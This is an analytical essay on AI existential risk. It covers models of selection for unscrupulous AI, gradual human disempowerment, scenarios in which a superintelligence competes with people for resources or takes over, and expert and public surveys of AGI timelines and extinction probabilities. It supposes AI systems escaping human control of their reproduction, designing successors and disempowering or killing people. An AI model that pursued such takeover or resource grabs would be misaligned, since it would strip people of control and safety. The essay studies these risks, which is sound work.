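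A small advantage can have a large effect over many generations. Let p be the share of AI systems that have few scruples, and suppose that each of them leaves w successors for every one left by a scrupulous system. After n generations their share is

pwⁿ ÷ (pwⁿ + 1 − p).

If AI systems that behave badly start at 1% of all systems and spread 10% faster than the rest (w = 1.1), they make up 54% after 50 generations and 99% after 100. If customers and courts punish bad behaviour enough to make these systems spread 10% slower than the rest (w = 0.9), their share falls to about one in 20,000 after 50 generations.

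Boudry and Friederich's main objection to Hendrycks, in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), is that the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Blind selection often produces selfish animals, but breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by choosing which dogs have puppies. Developers likewise choose which models to copy. They also borrow ideas from competitors and redesign systems from scratch, so AI does not evolve by small inherited changes as animals do.

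This is a good reply to the claim that competition must make AI selfish, but it is less reassuring about the kind of AI that competition will favour. As Boudry and Friederich say, everything in domestication depends on what the breeders want, and some breeders wanted vicious fighting dogs. A company might breed an AI that was loyal to its owner and harmful to everyone else. Boudry and Friederich also judge whether something is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. People control the reproduction of AI now, but they would lose that control to an AI that designed its own successors.

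### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if every AI did what its owner asked. They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but more because these institutions have always needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. No society has ever had to manage without that second protection, so it is easy to overlook.

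People have money to spend mainly because employers need their labour. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century. If AI did the work, that money would go to the AI's owners, or in some cases to AI systems that effectively owned themselves, and businesses would increasingly serve those customers instead.

Governments might change in a similar way. A state that relies on oil revenue can more easily ignore its citizens than one that relies on their taxes, and a state could come to rely on taxes from AI companies. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with machines might remove that check. In culture, harmful ideologies have needed enough people alive and well to spread them, a limit that would not apply to ideas that AI systems could spread among themselves.

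The obvious remedies can create new problems. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, nobody would have to be poor, but citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional process with many participants. Aligning each AI with its owner wouldn't prevent it, because the pressure to hand decisions to AI comes from competition between the owners. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who refuse to hand over decisions to lose out to those who agree, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

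Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of rapid and total displacement include the feedback that would worsen displacement but omit the feedback that would restrain it. Workers organise, voters change governments, and people also act on what they expect to happen, as depositors do when they empty a bank because of a rumour. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of superintelligence, before any superintelligence exists.

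Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they mostly describe how it would fail. They argue that companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, making resistance harder the longer people wait. Norway has drawn large revenues from oil for decades and remains a democracy, which suggests that habits and laws can keep a government responsive when financial incentives alone would not. Norway is only a partial test, though, because its soldiers, judges and civil servants are still people. Jedlička's objection makes it less likely that people would lose power smoothly, but it doesn't establish who would win the conflicts along the way.

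On this route, displacement could eventually be total, but it would not be rapid. People would have years to change course. The danger is that they would see little reason to do so while AI was making them richer.

### Losing control without dying out

Krueger (2026), who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks either route could end in human extinction. Losing control would not by itself cause extinction. Most animals have no control over what people do, and many species thrive anyway, though people have wiped out others they had nothing against. For people to die out, an AI would have to want them dead, or want something they need to live and not care enough about them to leave it alone.

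MIRI gives two reasons to expect rapid and total displacement. People could threaten a superintelligence by building a rival to it, and they use land, water and energy that it could use for something else. The threat from a rival is a reason to disarm people but not necessarily to kill them, since an AI that controlled the world's chip factories could stop people from building a rival and leave everyone alive. Competition for resources is the more serious reason, because it would continue after people had become harmless.

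Some optimists hope that trade would protect people. According to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trading even if one is better at everything. But the law doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. If the land that feeds one worker could instead power machines that did 50 times as much work, nobody would employ the worker for the price of the food. The law also assumes that neither side can take what the other has. MIRI gives the example of horses, which people replaced once they had cars.

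Horses did not die out, however. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and still had about 3 million by 1960, because some people had a use for them or were fond of them. A similar fall in the human population would be a catastrophe, but not extinction.

A superintelligence might give up very little by keeping people alive. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that had spread through the solar system could leave the whole planet alone and lose almost nothing. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that a billionaire doesn't hand a stranger 77 dollars just because it is a tiny part of a fortune. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a small sacrifice is enough reason to expect an AI to spare people, but it leaves open whether training on human writing and human approval would give an AI at least a slight concern for them. If the sacrifice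 is that small, a slight concern might be enough. The sacrifice would be much larger at the beginning, when the AI could reach only what was on Earth.

In the slow scenario, survival would depend on what people could still afford. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. If the economy grew tenfold while people's share of it fell from nearly all to a fifth, they would be about twice as rich as before but have little say in what the economy produced. If AI systems then bid up the price of land and energy until food cost four times as much, people could buy only half as much food as they can today. They might still survive if they owned enough land or could vote themselves a share of the harvest, but institutions would have to agree to this,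 and by then those institutions would no longer depend on people's consent.

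## Expert surveys and forecasts

Surveys about the future of AI now cover researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, but their questions differ so much that the answers are hard to compare.

### When experts expect human-level AI

In the best-known survey, from 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. The researchers' combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In a 2022 survey of 738 researchers, the 50% date was 2060.

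Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to fully automate every occupation. The 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the 50% date for machines that outperform people at every task. Such machines should be able to do every job, so the two dates should be close together. The gap is a good reason not to rely heavily on either date.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group ran another survey in 2024, with results "coming soon". The figures people usually quote therefore predate AI agents that can work for hours on their own.

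The closest thing to a replacement is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of scientists, industry leaders, economists and others who answer new questions every month. It also includes superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in tournaments for predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks. The system must also cost at most five times as much as human labour.

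The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. These dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, so the overall chances are lower. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039. A typical expert on this panel thinks AGI will probably come eventually, but would reject the claim that it must come within 15 years.

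The panel may be too slow to update, though. When the survey opened, AI could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Other groups expect AGI much sooner. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 survey of people who work in national security, reports a median best guess of 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 among entrants in its previous forecasting exercise.

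| Who answered | When | Event | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| National security specialists | 2026 | AGI | 2032 |
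| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | A 50% chance of AGI | 2033 |
| AI Futures Project forecasters | 2025 | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |

Tech Brew (2025) reports that 51% of the AI researchers who took part in one survey said AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, while 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral. The question gave no date, and respondents could agree while still believing that a ban could prevent AGI by stopping the research.

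### Acceleration, and what would follow from it

Researchers also disagree about whether human-level self-modifying AI would go on to surpass humans. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who were divided on whether recursive improvement is possible, how soon it might come and how dangerous it would be.

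For a small pilot study from August 2025, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to find out exactly what such people disagree about. The participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines more computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

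The median expert put the chance of this threefold acceleration at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 8%. When both groups supposed that AI was outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, which removed most of the disagreement, while the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%. The experts responded much more strongly to another hypothetical, in which a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They then thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained sceptical.

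The two groups disagreed much more about how acceleration would affect the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of Covid. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When asked to assume a threefold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar factors, so the ratio between them stayed about the same.

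Their written reasons explain some of the gap. The experts mostly assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI had arrived and that AGI would transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on the first point and doubted the second because they expected physical obstacles and human intervention. The two groups' disagreement resembles the one between the AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor over how quickly a capable AI could affect society. The superforecasters' record gives their scepticism some weight, but that record comes from forecasting ordinary world events that resolved within a few years. The experts were also an unusual group, since only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science. METR calls the results only suggestive.

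In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same through 2040. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies in that group would become authoritarian. That would be a different kind of disaster from displacement, since people would still be in charge.

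A more recent forecast is close to the claim that human-level self-modifying AI would inevitably be built. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI that "could autonomously build its own successor". His forecast doesn't address whether anyone would let the AI do so.

### The probability of extinction

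The most quoted figure, 5%, comes from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one.

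AI Impacts defends the result by pointing out that it asked about such outcomes in four slightly different ways, three of which produced a median of 5% and the other 10%. That is good evidence that small changes in wording didn't create the figure, but it doesn't answer the objection of Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined an invitation to participate. He thought many of the questions took the danger for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

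AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its survey, and about 14% took part. Roughly half of those who answered gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. If sceptics were more likely to decline, that median is too high. The share of all invited researchers who hold this view could range from about 7%, if everyone who stayed away would have given a lower figure, to about 93%, if none of them would have. Neither extreme is at all likely, but because most people didn't reply, the result could still be heavily biased despite the thousands of answers.

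Self-selection can also push estimates up, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to enter the field or attend a talk about it. Among the 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The audience at a public Harvard event gave a median of about 50% before the event. The Harvard question also added the word "unimpeded", which may have led some people to ignore the chance that somebody would stop the technology.

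AI researchers appear much calmer when asked to name their single greatest worry about AI: only 3% named existential risk in another survey. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance can still worry more about a harm that seems certain. In a separate survey of experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

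In IST's survey, 33% of the national security specialists expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. The 33% is the share of specialists who expected this outcome, not the probability they assigned to it. In the same survey, 40% gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050.

### Individual forecasts from late 2026

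In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that many colleagues in the industry privately feared superhuman AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Common Dreams reported. Several prominent researchers then publicly estimated the risk, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of their estimates. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who developed a standard way of training models on human feedback, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Way Into AI reports a numerical estimate that Christiano gave in November.

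| Person | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic | Human extinction | The next ten years | More than 10% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% |
| Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No date given | About 50% |
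| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | One year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

Averaging these estimates would be a mistake, because the takeover Christiano estimates need not kill anyone, and Williams's figure assumes that governments and companies fail to act. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) claims no precision for the 50% figure and uses it to convey that the most basic debates about AI safety are unresolved. Irving expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to determine the outcome, and wants them to pause development now.

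Such forecasts are almost impossible to score. If an AI takes over, nobody will be able to score them. If none does by November 2027, the evidence will favour someone who had said 1% over Christiano, but only by a ratio of 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. It would take about seven such years in a row for that ratio to reach even two to one.

Forecasts of what AI can do are easier to check. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI research automates itself, moved its dates later during 2025 and has since moved them sharply earlier. By November 2026, each of its forecasters expected AI to beat the top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028. They changed their minds mainly because METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. They also considered 2027 the most likely year for a superhuman AI researcher, though the most likely year can come well before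 the date by which the chance reaches 50%.

Forecasters did reasonably well on AI progress in 2025. The AI Futures Project found that their combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a good record on benchmarks doesn't yet support either timeline. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who had argued that AGI was decades away, could both predict next year's scores correctly and still disagree about whether those scores lead to AI that can do everything people do.

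### Mixing the chance of building it with the chance of stopping it

The probability that AI will cause extinction is the chance that someone builds a sufficiently powerful AI multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Suppose one researcher expects a ban to hold and sees only a 10% chance that anyone builds the AI, but a 50% chance that it would kill everyone if built. Another is certain that someone will build it and gives it a 5% chance of killing everyone. Both will put the probability of extinction at 5%, even though they disagree about whether anyone will build the AI.

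*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a related distinction. Some people give catastrophe a high probability because they think the world can't prevent it, and others because they think the world can but won't. If most people mean the second but everyone hears the first, their forecasts could become self-fulfilling, as talk of inevitability can.

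Separating the two parts requires an estimate of the chance of a binding international halt, and none of the figures above provides one. The closest evidence is a survey about governance in general, in which the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035. More than 80% thought AI governance would be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic institutions such as courts and regulators would keep up with AI. These answers are discouraging for a worldwide treaty, but they are weaker evidence about a deal between the United States and China, which could exist in an otherwise fragmented world.

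*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on what the risks are and how to address them, and predicts contradictory answers with no clear majority. It also notes that at the 2026 World Economic Forum the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. Researchers seem to want restraint more than they expect it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

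### What the public wants

Public support for a prohibition depends a good deal on how pollsters describe it. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute, in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll with similar results. People can hold that view whether they expect safety to be demonstrated in two years or never, so the 64% does not measure support for a permanent ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

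A different question produced the same percentage in October 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% called AI's development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Respondents could give any of these answers without supporting a particular law.

Many people fear that AI will cause human extinction, but they may fear other harms more. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. Concern has probably grown since then, but the two polls asked different questions,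 so comparing them doesn't show by how much.

The public is also less optimistic about AI in general than experts and superforecasters. On the LEAP panel, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

President Trump has opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. In the October poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half said the same about competing with China. Policymakers in Washington may therefore find rivalry with China a stronger argument against a ban than voters do.
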